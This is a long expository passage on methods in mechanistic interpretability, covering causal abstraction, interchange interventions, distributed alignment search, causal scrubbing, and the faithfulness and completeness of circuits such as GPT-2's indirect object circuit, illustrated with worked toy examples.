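Whether feature splitting is a problem depends on whether one expects a network to have a single natural division into parts. In a 2025 review of open problems, Lee Sharkey and colleagues described the aim as "carving neural networks at their joints", which suggests that such a division exists. If it does, two dictionaries that divide the network differently can't both be right, and researchers need a better method.

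Williams and colleagues reject the assumption that a network has "One True Decomposition". Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without deciding which are the real parts of an animal. Similarly, a broad feature and the narrower features it splits into may describe the same network at different levels. The best choice could depend on whether the researcher wants to control the network's outputs, understand how it handles new cases or detect deception. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

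This answer works well for the base64 case, where letters and digits fit inside the broader feature. It works less well when dictionaries disagree without differing in level or purpose. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues, which found that separately trained autoencoders can have different individual features. A researcher with a single purpose could therefore get different lists of parts from different training runs. But the subspaces that the features occupied did recur. A subspace is the set of points one can reach by combining certain directions. North and east together cover a flat map, and so do north-east and north-west, so two lists with no direction in common can still describe the same subspace.

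That finding gives each side some support. It suggests that the network's activity has structure independent of the researcher, but that this structure may not determine a single list of features. Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis and testing it against neighbouring levels. For instance, if a neuron seems to explain a behaviour, the researcher should check whether the rest of the population could support the behaviour without it.

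Gauderis and colleagues propose a more formal compromise: set a limit on how inaccurate an explanation may be, then choose the decomposition that allows the shortest explanation within that limit. The acceptable error and the length of a description depend partly on the reader's goals and existing concepts. Once the reader has fixed these, whether one decomposition gives a shorter explanation than another no longer depends on taste.

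## Testing whether a simplified account is true of the network

Researchers need a way to check a simple account of what a network's parts do, whichever parts they choose. Suppose someone thinks that a small network adds three numbers by computing $S=x_1+x_2$ and then outputting $S+x_3$. Correct outputs can't confirm this account, because a network could reach the same total in other ways. Networks A and B each have two hidden units between the inputs and the output, and each network outputs their sum.

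| Network | First hidden unit | Second hidden unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $x_1+x_2$ | $x_3$ | $x_1+x_2+x_3$ |
| B | $x_1+x_2/2$ | $x_2/2+x_3$ | $x_1+x_2+x_3$ |

Networks A and B give the same output for every input. For (1, 2, 3), for example, both output 6. But A has a hidden unit whose activity equals $S$, while B divides $x_2$ equally between its two hidden units, so only an experiment on the hidden units can show the difference.

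### What causal abstraction requires

Causal abstraction is a formal relation between a detailed model of a system and a simpler one. Here the detailed model is the network, with its inputs, hidden units and output. The simpler model contains only $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$, $S$ and the output.

Two maps connect the models. One translates states. For network A, it assigns the first hidden unit's activity to $S$, keeps the inputs and output as they are, and ignores the second hidden unit. The other translates interventions, so setting the first hidden unit to 8 corresponds to setting $S$ to 8.

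A researcher can now work out the effect of an intervention by two routes. One is to intervene on the network, let it finish computing, and translate the resulting state. The other is to translate the intervention, carry it out on the simple model, and let that model finish. The simple model is a causal abstraction of the network if both routes always lead to the same state. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, write the requirement as

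$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal L_I)\big)=\mathrm{Solve}\big(\mathcal H_{\omega(I)}\big)\quad\text{for every } I \text{ that } \omega \text{ can translate.}$$

Here $\mathcal L$ is the detailed, low-level model and $\mathcal H$ is the simple, high-level one. $I$ is an intervention on the detailed model, and $\mathcal L_I$ is that model with $I$ applied. $\mathrm{Solve}$ gives every variable's final value. The map $\tau$ translates states and $\omega$ translates interventions, so $\mathcal H_{\omega(I)}$ is the simple model after the corresponding intervention. Neither map has to cover everything in the network, but every state of the simple model, and every intervention on it, must correspond to something in the network. If one intervention includes another, its translation must include the other's translation.

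For neural networks, researchers mostly use a version called constructive abstraction. Each variable in the simple model corresponds to its own group of network variables, the groups don't overlap, and the map leaves out any remaining network variables.

### Telling the two networks apart

An interchange intervention runs the network on one input, the base, but replaces one part's activity with the activity that part has on another input, the source. Researchers can make the same swap with the corresponding variable, $S$, in the simple model. They don't need to know beforehand how the network encodes $S$, because they treat whatever activity the source produces in that part as the source's value of $S$.

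Suppose the base input is (1, 2, 3), the source input is (4, 4, 5), and we replace the first hidden unit's value in the base run with its value from the source run. The hypothesis predicts an output of 11, because $S$ is 8 in the source and $x_3$ is 3 in the base. In network A, the first unit becomes 8 and the second stays at 3, so the output is 11. In network B, the first unit becomes $4+4/2=6$ and the second stays at $2/2+3=4$. The output is 10, so the account is false of B.

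If $b_2$ and $s_2$ are the values of $x_2$ in the base and the source, B's output differs from the prediction by $(b_2-s_2)/2$. The error is zero whenever the two inputs have the same $x_2$, so a researcher who tested only inputs with $x_2=0$ would find that B passes every time. That finding would be correct for those inputs, because with $x_2$ fixed at zero, B's hidden units are $x_1$ and $x_3$, the same as A's. The result holds for the network over the range of inputs tested, so a researcher who wants an account of addition in general has to vary $x_2$.

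B does not carry $S$ even in a pattern spread over both hidden units. The inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 0, 4) both give these units the activities 2 and 4, although $S$ is 3 for the first input and 2 for the second. Since the hidden layer is in the same state for both inputs, $S$ cannot be recovered from it. Geiger and colleagues observe that an abstraction fails whenever inputs that need different values of a variable produce the same activity in the part of the network assigned to that variable.

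### Interchange intervention accuracy

A trained network rarely passes every swap, so researchers report a score. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps after which the network and the simple model give the same output. For $n$ swaps,

$$\mathrm{IIA}=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\big[y^{(j)}_{\mathcal L}=y^{(j)}_{\mathcal H}\big],$$

where $y^{(j)}_{\mathcal L}$ and $y^{(j)}_{\mathcal H}$ are the outputs of the network and the simple model after swap $j$, and $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Network A scores 100 per cent. If $x_2$ is equally likely to be any digit from 0 to 9, the base and source share the same $x_2$ in a tenth of cases, so B scores 10 per cent. If $x_2$ is only ever 0 or 1, B's score rises to 50 per cent without any change to the network.

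Geiger and colleagues illustrate the full procedure with a task about two pairs of shapes. The right answer is "true" if both pairs match or if neither does. A simple algorithm checks each pair separately and then checks whether the two results agree. Geiger and colleagues set the weights of a small network by hand so that four hidden units compare the first pair and four others compare the second. With three possible shapes there are 81 inputs, which give 6,561 combinations of a base and one source, and 531,441 of a base and two sources. They used a program to confirm that the algorithm and the network agree on every combination. A language model has far too many possible inputs to test every combination, so researchers have to test a sample.

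A high score can also be less impressive than it looks. Suppose a researcher swaps a part of the shape network that has no effect on the answer. The network still gives the right answer for the base input, which is also the predicted answer whenever the first pair matches in both the base and the source, or in neither. If all shapes are equally likely, that happens in five cases out of nine, so the irrelevant part scores 56 per cent. A researcher should therefore compare the score with that of an irrelevant part, or look separately at swaps that should change the answer.

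Interchange intervention accuracy also measures only the output, not the simple model's other variables or how they depend on one another, as *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out. The formal requirement is stricter, since $\tau$ has to give the right value for every variable in the simple model.

### How a test can justify an omission

Geiger and colleagues prove that any constructive map from a network to a simple model combines three operations: ignoring some variables (such as a car's mud-flaps), merging several variables into one (such as the motions of gas molecules into a temperature), and treating different values of a variable as the same (such as scarlet and maroon).

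If the simple model passes the test, the researcher has evidence that each of these omissions is harmless for the purpose at hand, because the omitted details don't disturb the model's predictions under intervention. Researchers can therefore test Woodward's idea of conditional irrelevance by experiment. The test also makes Kaplan and Craver's mapping requirement precise, because the researcher has to specify which part of the network corresponds to each variable and then check that the dependencies match.

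An omission can be harmless for a network's ordinary behaviour and still fail. One of the small networks that Geiger and colleagues use finds the larger of two positive numbers. It has three hidden units,

$$a=\max(0,x_1-x_2),\qquad b=\max(0,x_2-x_1),\qquad c=x_1+x_2,$$

and outputs half their sum. They simplify it by ignoring $c$, merging $a$ and $b$, and then keeping only the answer to the question "Is $x_1$ at least as large as $x_2$?" The resulting model outputs $x_1$ if the answer is yes and $x_2$ if it is no, which is right for every input.

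They present the result as a valid abstraction, but the last simplification fails an interchange test. Suppose we run the network on the base input (1, 3) but set $a$ and $b$ to their values from the source input (5, 2). These are $a=3$ and $b=0$, and $c$ is still 4, so the network outputs 3.5. In the simple model, the swapped answer is "yes", so it outputs the base input's $x_1$, which is 1. The network uses the size of the difference between the numbers, while the simple model keeps only which one is larger. If the model keeps the values of $a$ and $b$, it also predicts 3.5 and passes. An account of how the network's parts produce the output must therefore include the size of the difference, although an account of only what the network outputs can omit it.

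Passing the test doesn't make a simple model informative either. A model that goes straight from the inputs to $x_1+x_2+x_3$ is true of both A and B, but it describes nothing that happens in their hidden units, so no swap can show it to be false.

### Searching for the right directions

In the examples so far, single units or groups of units carried the variables. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) notes that networks often spread a variable over overlapping directions in their activity instead. Suppose network C has hidden units $S+x_3$ and $S-x_3$ and outputs the first unit, so it also adds three numbers correctly. The same base as before gives these units activities of 6 and 0, and the same source gives them 13 and 3. The hypothesis predicts an output of 11 after the swap. Swapping the first unit gives 13, and swapping the second leaves the output at 6, so neither unit carries $S$.

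Yet the account is true of C. Half the sum of the two units is $S$, and half their difference is $x_3$. The researcher can change $S$ from 3 to 8 while keeping $x_3$ at 3. The activities are then 11 and 5, and the output is 11. On a graph with one axis for each unit, this replaces the position along the diagonal and keeps the position perpendicular to it.

Distributed alignment search finds such directions by training. For a layer with $d$ units, let $\mathbf h_b$ and $\mathbf h_s$ be the lists of activities for the base and the source. The method looks for $k$ directions at right angles to one another, which form the columns of a matrix $R$, and swaps only what lies along them:

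$$\mathbf h'=\mathbf h_b+RR^{\top}(\mathbf h_s-\mathbf h_b).$$

The difference $\mathbf h_s-\mathbf h_b$ is the change that swapping the whole layer would make. Multiplying it by $RR^{\top}$ keeps only the part along the chosen directions. In network C, the difference is (7, 3), the part along the diagonal is (5, 5), and adding this to (6, 0) gives (11, 5).

Training starts from arbitrary directions. The computer performs many swaps, compares the network's output after each with the simple model's prediction, and adjusts $R$ to make the predicted output more likely. The network's own weights stay frozen (*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, 2025). Researchers then measure interchange intervention accuracy on new swaps. The standard method doesn't determine the number of directions, $k$, so researchers have to try several values, according to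 *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026), which uses the method to study how language models choose pronouns.

Geiger and others also trained a network on the shape task instead of setting its weights by hand. The trained weights did not show whether the network used the simple algorithm, but the researchers report using distributed alignment search to find a rotation of its hidden activity under which the algorithm was an abstraction of the network.

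In 2023, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues used the method on Alpaca, a language model. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) credits this work with making interchange interventions practical beyond small, controlled settings. The model had to decide whether a price lay between two limits. A simple account of this task has two yes-or-no variables, one for whether the price is above the lower limit and one for whether it is below the upper limit. Suppose the base question is whether 9 lies between 2 and 8, and the source question is whether 5 lies between 3 and 7. If the account is right and the search has found the variable for the upper limit, copying that variable's value from the source into the base should change the base answer from "no" to "yes".

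Jing Huang and colleagues followed this up in 2025 with variants of such tasks, such as giving prices in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) reports that finding the variables inside a model helped to predict its behaviour on variants where other methods of prediction could fail. Roughly, the model answered correctly when it had fitted the new input into the procedure it already used. Successful prediction on these variants is better evidence than a high score on more inputs of the original kind, because the training that found the directions could have exploited peculiarities of those inputs.

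Distributed alignment search can also help researchers decide between procedures that give the same answers. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) finds that the language model Llama reasons about cyclic concepts, such as months, using ordinary base-10 addition. To find the month eight months after September, for example, a model could add 8 to 9, get 17, and subtract 12 to reach the fifth month, May. It could also count round the calendar without ever representing 17. Both procedures give "May", so correct answers alone can't show which one a model uses.

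### Causal scrubbing

Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed a different test, causal scrubbing, in 2022. The experimenter makes only changes that should have no effect if the account is true, then checks whether the network still performs as well as before.

Suppose the account of the adding network assigns $S$ to the first hidden unit and $x_3$ to the second. For the base (1, 2, 3), the first unit should matter only because $S$ is 3, so the experimenter can replace its activity with its activity on (3, 0, 7), where $S$ is also 3. The second unit's activity can likewise come from (9, 4, 3), where $x_3$ is still 3. The output should remain 6. Network A gives $3+3=6$, but B gives $3+5=8$, so causal scrubbing also shows that the account is false of B.

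In a larger network, the experimenter applies this procedure to every connection, working back from the output to the inputs. If a connection matters according to the account, they take its activity from a random input that agrees with the base on the relevant variable; otherwise, they take it from any random input. This tests what the account leaves out more thoroughly than ordinary interchange interventions do, because those directly change only the parts of the network that correspond to variables in the simple model.

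Causal scrubbing never intervenes on the simple model. It uses that model only to choose which inputs are interchangeable, so an account can pass even if it gets the rest of the computation wrong. Suppose someone claims that network A outputs $S-x_3$. The permitted swaps are the same as before, and A still outputs 6, so the false account passes. Comparing A's output with the account's would reveal the error, since $S-x_3$ is 0 for this input.

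An account that treats every detail as relevant passes too, because it permits swaps only between inputs that agree on all of them. Causal scrubbing can therefore show that an account leaves out too much, but not that it leaves out enough to be useful. The choice of score also matters. If B outputs 7 on one scrubbed run and 5 on another, the average is still 6, and an experimenter who compares only average outputs will miss both errors.

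### How much error to accept

Researchers usually can't expect a simple model to be an exact causal abstraction of a large trained network. Geiger and colleagues therefore define approximate abstraction, in which researchers choose how to compare the states of the simple model and the network, how often to sample each intervention, and how to combine the results into one score. They accept the simple model if its score reaches some cutoff. Interchange intervention accuracy is the special case that scores each intervention 1 if the outputs match and 0 if they differ, then averages these scores.

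Whether a simplified account seems accurate enough can depend on how its errors are scored. In an example from Geiger and colleagues, a detailed model adds two whole numbers, while a simple one rounds each number down to a multiple of ten before adding. For 17 and 25, the simple model adds 10 and 20 to get 30, but the true total of 42 rounds down to 40. The simple model is wrong by 10 whenever the last digits add up to 10 or more, as they do for 45 of the 100 possible pairs. Its average error is therefore 4.5, it is exactly right 55 per cent of the time, and its largest error is 10. It may be accurate enough for estimating sums in the thousands, but not for adding prices under twenty pounds.

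How much error is tolerable also depends on the contrast being explained. GPT-2's average margin between "Mary" and "John" was 3.56. An account that mispredicts that margin by 1 still predicts the right name, so it may explain why the model favours "Mary" over "John", but it doesn't explain why the margin is 3.56 rather than 4.56.

Geiger and colleagues let the user decide how faithful an account must be, and suggest that safety may require a perfectly faithful account for some kinds of input but not for others. An average over all inputs can't show whether an account meets such a standard, because the errors may all fall on the inputs that matter most. Researchers who accept an approximate account should therefore report on which inputs it fails, as well as how often.

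### Checking the tests on systems with known answers

These measures are useful only if they distinguish true accounts from false ones, but for most trained networks nobody knows the true account. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares more than thirty measures on ten simulated systems with established explanations. These include a gas, a predator and prey population, a gene network, a computer processor, and a transformer that a program built to sort numbers. The paper pairs a correct account of each system with deliberately faulty ones.

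Measures that compared only outputs, statistical patterns or information content did not reliably separate the correct accounts from the faulty ones. Measures based on causal abstraction did best. Méloux and colleagues also designed their own measure, the causal abstraction error. To calculate it, they intervene on one or more variables, compare the two models' results, and average the differences. They sometimes also disturb parts of the system that the account ignores.

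They then built six small cases to show which faults particular measures miss. In one, the account runs from an input through an intermediate variable $m$ to an output. The faulty version also has a backup route through two parts the account ignores, $p$ and $q$, which turns the output on if exactly one of them is on. Normally $p$ and $q$ are both on or both off, so the route does nothing. If $m$ and $q$ are off and an experimenter switches on $p$ alone, the output comes on, although the account predicts it will stay off. Interchange intervention accuracy did not detect this fault, and neither did the version of the new measure that left ignored parts alone. The full version detected all six faults.

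Interchange intervention accuracy caught only two of the six, but some of these failures matter less than they seem to. In another case, the system computes $m=2x$ and outputs $m+3$, while the faulty account computes $m=3x$ and outputs $\tfrac23m+3$. Both output $2x+3$, and they still agree after any interchange of $m$. The account is false only if its $m$ must equal the system's $m$. If the map between them may multiply the system's $m$ by 1.5, the account is true, just as measurements in feet and metres can describe the same distance. Researchers don't know beforehand what scale a neural network's variable uses, so they often want a measure that ignores scale.

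Two of the results that Méloux and colleagues report don't fit the usual definition of interchange intervention accuracy. In the first, a system computes $m=2x+1$ and then outputs $1.5m+0.5$, while the faulty account computes the output directly from $x$, as $3x+2$. With a base of $x=1$ and a source of $x=5$, swapping $m$ makes the system output 17, but the account still predicts 5. They report that the measure did not detect this fault. In the second, they report that it detected an error in an account that was wrong only about a value of $m$ that no input produces, although an interchange can never introduce such a value. Their implementation probably samples interventions differently, so their ranking of this measure may not apply to the way other researchers use it.

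The evidence for testing ignored parts also comes from only a few systems. In most of the ten systems, the account ignores nothing that the experimenter could disturb, so the two versions of the new measure are the same test. Apart from the small cases built for the purpose, the extra check applies only to the gene network and a logic circuit. The one transformer in the study followed a program that its makers already knew, whereas a trained network may have no equally clean account.

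A further experiment measured how many interventions it takes to find a rare error. Méloux and colleagues used transformers that ranked the numbers in lists of up to 15, and a faulty account that went wrong only when the first number was the smallest. In a list of length $\ell$ this happens once in $\ell$ cases. The number of interventions needed to detect the fault 95 per cent of the time grew in proportion, to roughly $2.5\ell$, or about 38 for a list of 15. The size of the transformer made little difference. Thirty interventions were enough for most of the other faults they tested, but this doesn't make thirty a safe number in general. If an account fails on one input in a thousand, a researcher needs about 3,000 random trials for a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one failure:

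$$1-(1-0.001)^{3000}\approx 0.95.$$

### What it takes to implement a computation

When a simple model passes, researchers often go further and describe the network as carrying out the model's algorithm. Philosophers have long argued about when a physical system implements a computation. Hilary Putnam and John Searle pointed out that if any mapping from physical states to computational states counts, almost any object implements almost any computation. A common reply is that the system's causes and effects must match the steps of the computation, even in circumstances that never arise.

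Geiger, Harding and Icard use causal abstraction to make this reply precise. Their principle of "no computation without abstraction" holds that a system implements a computation only if the computation is a constructive abstraction of the system, possibly after we redescribe the system in new variables without losing information. Network C needed such a redescription because its variables lay along directions rather than in single units.

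The principle gives a necessary condition, but they discuss a circuit that raises doubt about whether the condition is also sufficient. The circuit solves the task about two pairs of shapes. One part checks whether the first pair matches. A second part works out the final answer directly from all four shapes, and the output copies it. No part checks the second pair alone. But one can define a new variable that is true when the two parts agree, which happens exactly when the second pair matches. Described with this variable, the circuit implements the algorithm that checks each pair separately. However, to change the result for the first pair, an experimenter has to set the value of the first part and also rewire the second so that it responds only to the second pair.

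Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to accept that this circuit really compares the pairs separately, though many people would deny it, as long as the aim is to explain one precisely defined behaviour. Their reason is that the redescription can be used to work out what would happen if things were different and to control the circuit. Their reservation is that a researcher who attributes an algorithm to a network usually expects it to keep working for new inputs, and a contrived redescription gives little reason to expect that. This is one argument for preferring simple maps such as rotations, and it matters more because there are proofs that sufficiently flexible maps can make the test trivial.

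They apply the same reasoning to what a part of a network represents. They require that the part carry information about some property, that the network use this information in the task, and that the part be able to misrepresent the property. Interchange interventions can supply evidence of use and misrepresentation. Suppose two shapes match, but replacing the part's activity with its activity from another input makes the network answer as though they differed. The part has then misrepresented the pair, and the network has used the false information. To test whether the part represents sameness in general, a researcher could introduce arrows pointing up or down, which the network can tell apart but has never had to compare. If the same part registers that two arrows match, it represents more than the sameness of familiar shapes. If the network fails, the original account may still be true,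 but only of the shapes.

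## Testing whether a circuit leaves anything out

The tests described so far start from an account of what a network computes, but researchers often claim only that a particular circuit produces a behaviour. They can test this claim without knowing what each part does, by ablating everything outside the circuit and checking whether the behaviour remains. But a circuit can pass this test and still lack parts that the network uses. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed three criteria for evaluating a circuit when they published theirs for the indirect object task.

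### Faithfulness, circuit completeness and minimality

Let $F$ be a score for the behaviour, such as GPT-2's average margin between "Mary" and "John". $F(M)$ is the score of the whole network $M$, and $F(C)$ is the score when the experimenter ablates everything outside the circuit $C$. Let $K$ be any set of parts of the circuit, possibly empty, and let $C\setminus K$ be the circuit without those parts.

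A circuit is faithful if it scores about the same as the whole network:

$$|F(M)-F(C)|\approx 0.$$

It is complete if circuit and network still agree after the experimenter removes the same parts from both, whichever parts those are:

$$|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|\approx 0\quad\text{for every }K\subseteq C.$$

It is minimal if every part does some work. For each part $v$, there must be some set $K$ of other parts such that, once $K$ is gone, removing $v$ as well changes the score substantially:

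$$|F(C\setminus(K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)|\gg 0.$$

Suppose a network has three attention heads, A, B and D. The network scores 1 if it has either A or B and 0 if it has neither, and D does nothing.

| Removed from both | Circuit {A} | Circuit {A, B} | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | – | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | – | 0 | 0 |

The circuit {A} is faithful because it scores 1, like the network. But removing A drops the circuit's score to 0, while the network still scores 1 because B still works, so {A} is incomplete. The circuit {A, B} matches the network's score in every row.

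The circuit {A, B} is also minimal. Removing A alone does not change the score, but removing A after B lowers it from 1 to 0, which is why the criterion allows any choice of $K$. The circuit {A, B, D} is faithful and complete but not minimal, because removing D never changes the score.

### How closely the criteria match "all and only"

Craver and Kaplan's Salmon-completeness requires all and only the factors relevant to a contrast. Circuit completeness roughly tests the "all", and minimality the "only".

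The match is loose partly because of backup parts. Suppose B is inactive unless A fails. B then plays no part in why the undamaged network outputs "Mary" rather than "John", so an explanation of that contrast could leave it out. A complete circuit must still include B, because the test also covers how the network behaves when damaged, and B explains why the network keeps working without A.

A circuit can also pass the completeness test while leaving out relevant parts. Suppose head A adds 1 to the score, head E adds 0.5 and head G subtracts 0.5. The circuit {A} and the network both score 1, and without A both score 0. The circuit passes all three tests, even though E and G each change the score. The completeness test doesn't detect them because $K$ contains only parts of the circuit, so E and G are always both present in the network and both absent from the circuit. An experimenter could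 find them by ablating parts outside the circuit one at a time.

Minimality is a weak test of whether a circuit contains only relevant parts, since a part passes if it matters after some removal of other parts, however unusual. Researchers also have to decide how large a change counts. All three criteria apply to a list of parts, but a mechanistic explanation also includes what the parts do, so someone could find a complete and minimal circuit and still describe every head in it wrongly.

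### The indirect object circuit

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. Wang and colleagues included 26 of them in their circuit and sorted these into seven groups.

| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about a word to the position after it |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Signal that "John" has occurred before, and where |
| Induction | 4 | Send a similar signal, using what the previous token heads copied |
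| S-inhibition | 4 | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Help to supply the answer when the name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads when they checked for copies they might have missed. They ablated all three name movers at once, expecting the circuit to fail, but the margin fell by only 5 per cent because other heads had taken over. The team added to the circuit the eight heads that had the largest direct effect after the ablation and were not already in another group. Four of these normally behave much like name movers, while the others do various things, such as attending mainly to "John". The team suspected that the backups arose from dropout, a training method that randomly switches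 off parts of a network, but did not test this.

The complete circuit's margin differed from the network's 3.56 by 0.46, so its faithfulness was 87 per cent. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads was more faithful, differing by only 0.1. But when the experimenters removed the same group of heads from the network and the smaller circuit, the network often kept a much higher margin. The smaller circuit may have scored well on faithfulness because it omitted both heads that raise the margin and heads that lower it, like E and G in the example.

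The 26-head circuit did better on circuit completeness but still failed. It stayed close to the network when the team removed random sets of heads or whole groups. The team then searched for the most damaging sets by adding one head at a time, and found some for which the gap between circuit and network reached 3.09, nearly the network's original margin. These sets mixed heads from several groups, and the team could not say what the circuit was missing.

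In the minimality test, every head changed the margin by at least 1 per cent of 3.56 for some choice of $K$, but the heads varied greatly in importance. When all three duplicate token heads were missing, restoring one raised the margin from 0.60 to 1.90. Restoring either of the two weakest backup heads raised it from 0.41 to 0.45, and only after the team had removed the other heads that copy names.

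None of these scores covers the MLP blocks, which the team left running throughout. When they ablated every MLP block after the first, the network preferred the wrong name by an average margin of 1.1. The 87 per cent therefore measures how well the chosen heads can replace the full set of heads when the MLP blocks are working. An explanation of the whole computation would have to include what those blocks do.

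### Why nobody checks every subset

A circuit of 26 heads has $2^{26}$ subsets, or about 67 million. For each one, an experimenter would have to run both the circuit and the network on many sentences. Each additional part doubles the number of subsets, so a circuit of 100 parts has more than $10^{30}$, and faster computers barely help. There is also no general shortcut that relies only on the scores, because unless the experimenter knows something about how the parts combine, the circuit and the network could disagree on the only subset left unchecked.

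Wang and colleagues tried ten random subsets. If a quarter of all subsets revealed a large gap, a random sample of ten would miss it about 6 per cent of the time. Random subsets are also mostly medium-sized. Only about one in 23,000 contains three heads or fewer, so random sampling hardly tests what happens when a few heads fail.

Removing whole groups of heads makes better use of what the researchers know, because heads with the same role are likely to replace one another. But it can't find replacements between groups or ones that nobody suspects.

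A greedy search, which removes one part at a time and keeps the removals that widen the gap most, can find such sets. A single failure shows that a circuit is incomplete, but the search can miss failures, so finding none doesn't show that the circuit is complete. Suppose any one of three heads is enough for the behaviour, and the circuit contains only two of them. If the search removes either of the two, the circuit and the network both still score 1. The gap appears only when both heads are removed, so the first removal gives no sign of it.

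### How the method of ablation changes the score

A faithfulness score depends on many experimental choices. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) list six, including whether to ablate heads or connections, what activity to substitute, and whether to distinguish between positions in the sentence. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all the same choices.

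Miller and colleagues then retested the indirect object circuit, which Wang and colleagues had described as connections at particular positions but had tested by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated the connections outside the circuit, the median score was well over 100 per cent, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the network did. Scores were lower when they substituted activity from a single other sentence rather than an average, and when they ablated at every position rather than only at those outside the circuit's description. Some combinations of these choices gave scores below zero, meaning that the circuit favoured the wrong name.

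A circuit's score also depends on how results are averaged across prompts. Suppose the network's margins on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. The circuit's average margin is 89 per cent of the network's. But the circuit recovers 75 per cent of the network's margin on the first prompt and 200 per cent on the second, which average to 138 per cent. Wang and colleagues compared the average margins. Miller and colleagues found that averaging the percentages instead gave the same circuit a substantially higher score.

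Scores also varied widely between prompts. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores reached tens of thousands of per cent, as can happen when the network's own margin is close to zero. A circuit that is too strong on some prompts and too weak on others can have a good average score even if it describes few individual prompts accurately. This variation is a more serious problem for the 87 per cent figure than the choice between heads and connections, because it arises even within a single method.

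Miller and colleagues also studied a tiny transformer whose weights had been set by a program to follow a known procedure. It calculates what proportion of the letters so far are "x". One connection carries only information about position, which is the same for every input, so replacing its activity with its activity on another input changes nothing, but setting it to zero ruins the result. Earlier researchers had counted this connection as part of the correct circuit and faulted three automatic search methods for missing it, although those methods had tested connections by substituting activity from other inputs. When Miller and colleagues defined the correct circuit using the same kind of replacement, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

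The same network therefore has two correct circuits for the same inputs. Like the bicycle's bottom bracket, the connection belongs in the explanation only for some contrasts, and the replacement activity partly determines the contrast. Comparisons of scores are misleading when researchers don't say which contrast they tested.

### Comparing circuits with chance

Researchers also need to know what score would be impressive. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) designs statistical tests for this and applies them to six published circuits. Two were built into small transformers by programs, and researchers found the other four in trained transformers.

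They began with three strict tests:

- **Equivalence:** on a random prompt, the circuit should be about as likely to outscore the network as the other way round.
- **Independence:** once the experimenter removes the circuit, the scores of what remains should bear no statistical relation to the whole network's scores.
- **Minimality:** removing any connection should matter more than removing a connection from a random path that the experimenter has just added.

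The two built-in circuits passed all three tests. A circuit for continuing repeated sequences passed the independence and minimality tests, and one for completing program documentation passed only the minimality test. The indirect object circuit failed all three, and so did a GPT-2 circuit for choosing a later year in sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19".

The equivalence test detects whether a circuit's errors consistently go in one direction, regardless of their size, so failing it is not always serious. A circuit that scores a thousandth higher than the network on every prompt fails, but one that scores 3 too high on half the prompts and 3 too low on the rest passes. Passing the equivalence or independence test is also weak evidence, because it means only that the test detected no difference, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss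 a real one.

In their minimality test, Shi and colleagues could remove about 20 per cent of the indirect object circuit's connections, and about half of the later-year circuit's, with little effect on faithfulness. This doesn't necessarily contradict Wang and colleagues' finding that every head mattered, because Shi and colleagues tested connections rather than heads, and tested each one with the rest of the circuit in place. By that method, A and B in the three-head example would both look unnecessary, since each can replace the other. The removed connections may include backups as well as useless ones.

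The circuits did much better when compared with random ones. The indirect object and later-year circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits 90 per cent as large as the whole network. The other two trained circuits beat random ones 30 per cent as large as the network. Removing any of the four circuits also did more damage than removing an equally large random set of connections from outside it. So these circuits contain parts that matter especially for their tasks, even if they don't contain all and only those parts.

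Removing a circuit is hard to interpret as a test because, in the indirect object and later-year tasks, replacing the circuit's activity with activity from an altered prompt did more damage than replacing the whole network's activity in the same way. This did not happen when the activity was set to zero instead. A network running partly on one prompt and partly on another may be in a state that neither prompt would produce.

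### Rewarding small circuits

Several recent methods look for the smallest circuit that reproduces a behaviour. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced a benchmark that compares such methods on four tasks and five models. For each method, they measure faithfulness at sizes from 0.1 per cent of the network's connections to all of them, so that the result doesn't depend on where a researcher chooses to stop. They define faithfulness as

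$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the margin between two answers and $\varnothing$ is the network with everything ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit matches the network. One measure, the circuit-model distance, is the average gap between $f$ and 1 across sizes:

$$\mathrm{CMD}=\int_0^1|1-f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

Here $C_k$ is the circuit the method finds when it may use a share $k$ of the network's connections, and the best possible score is 0. A second measure averages $f$ itself, so a circuit that does the task better than the network scores higher than one that only matches it. Mueller and colleagues separate the two measures because researchers have different goals. Someone looking for the parts that help with a task can use the second measure, but an explanation of everything the network does should also include parts that make the network do worse,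 such as the negative name movers.

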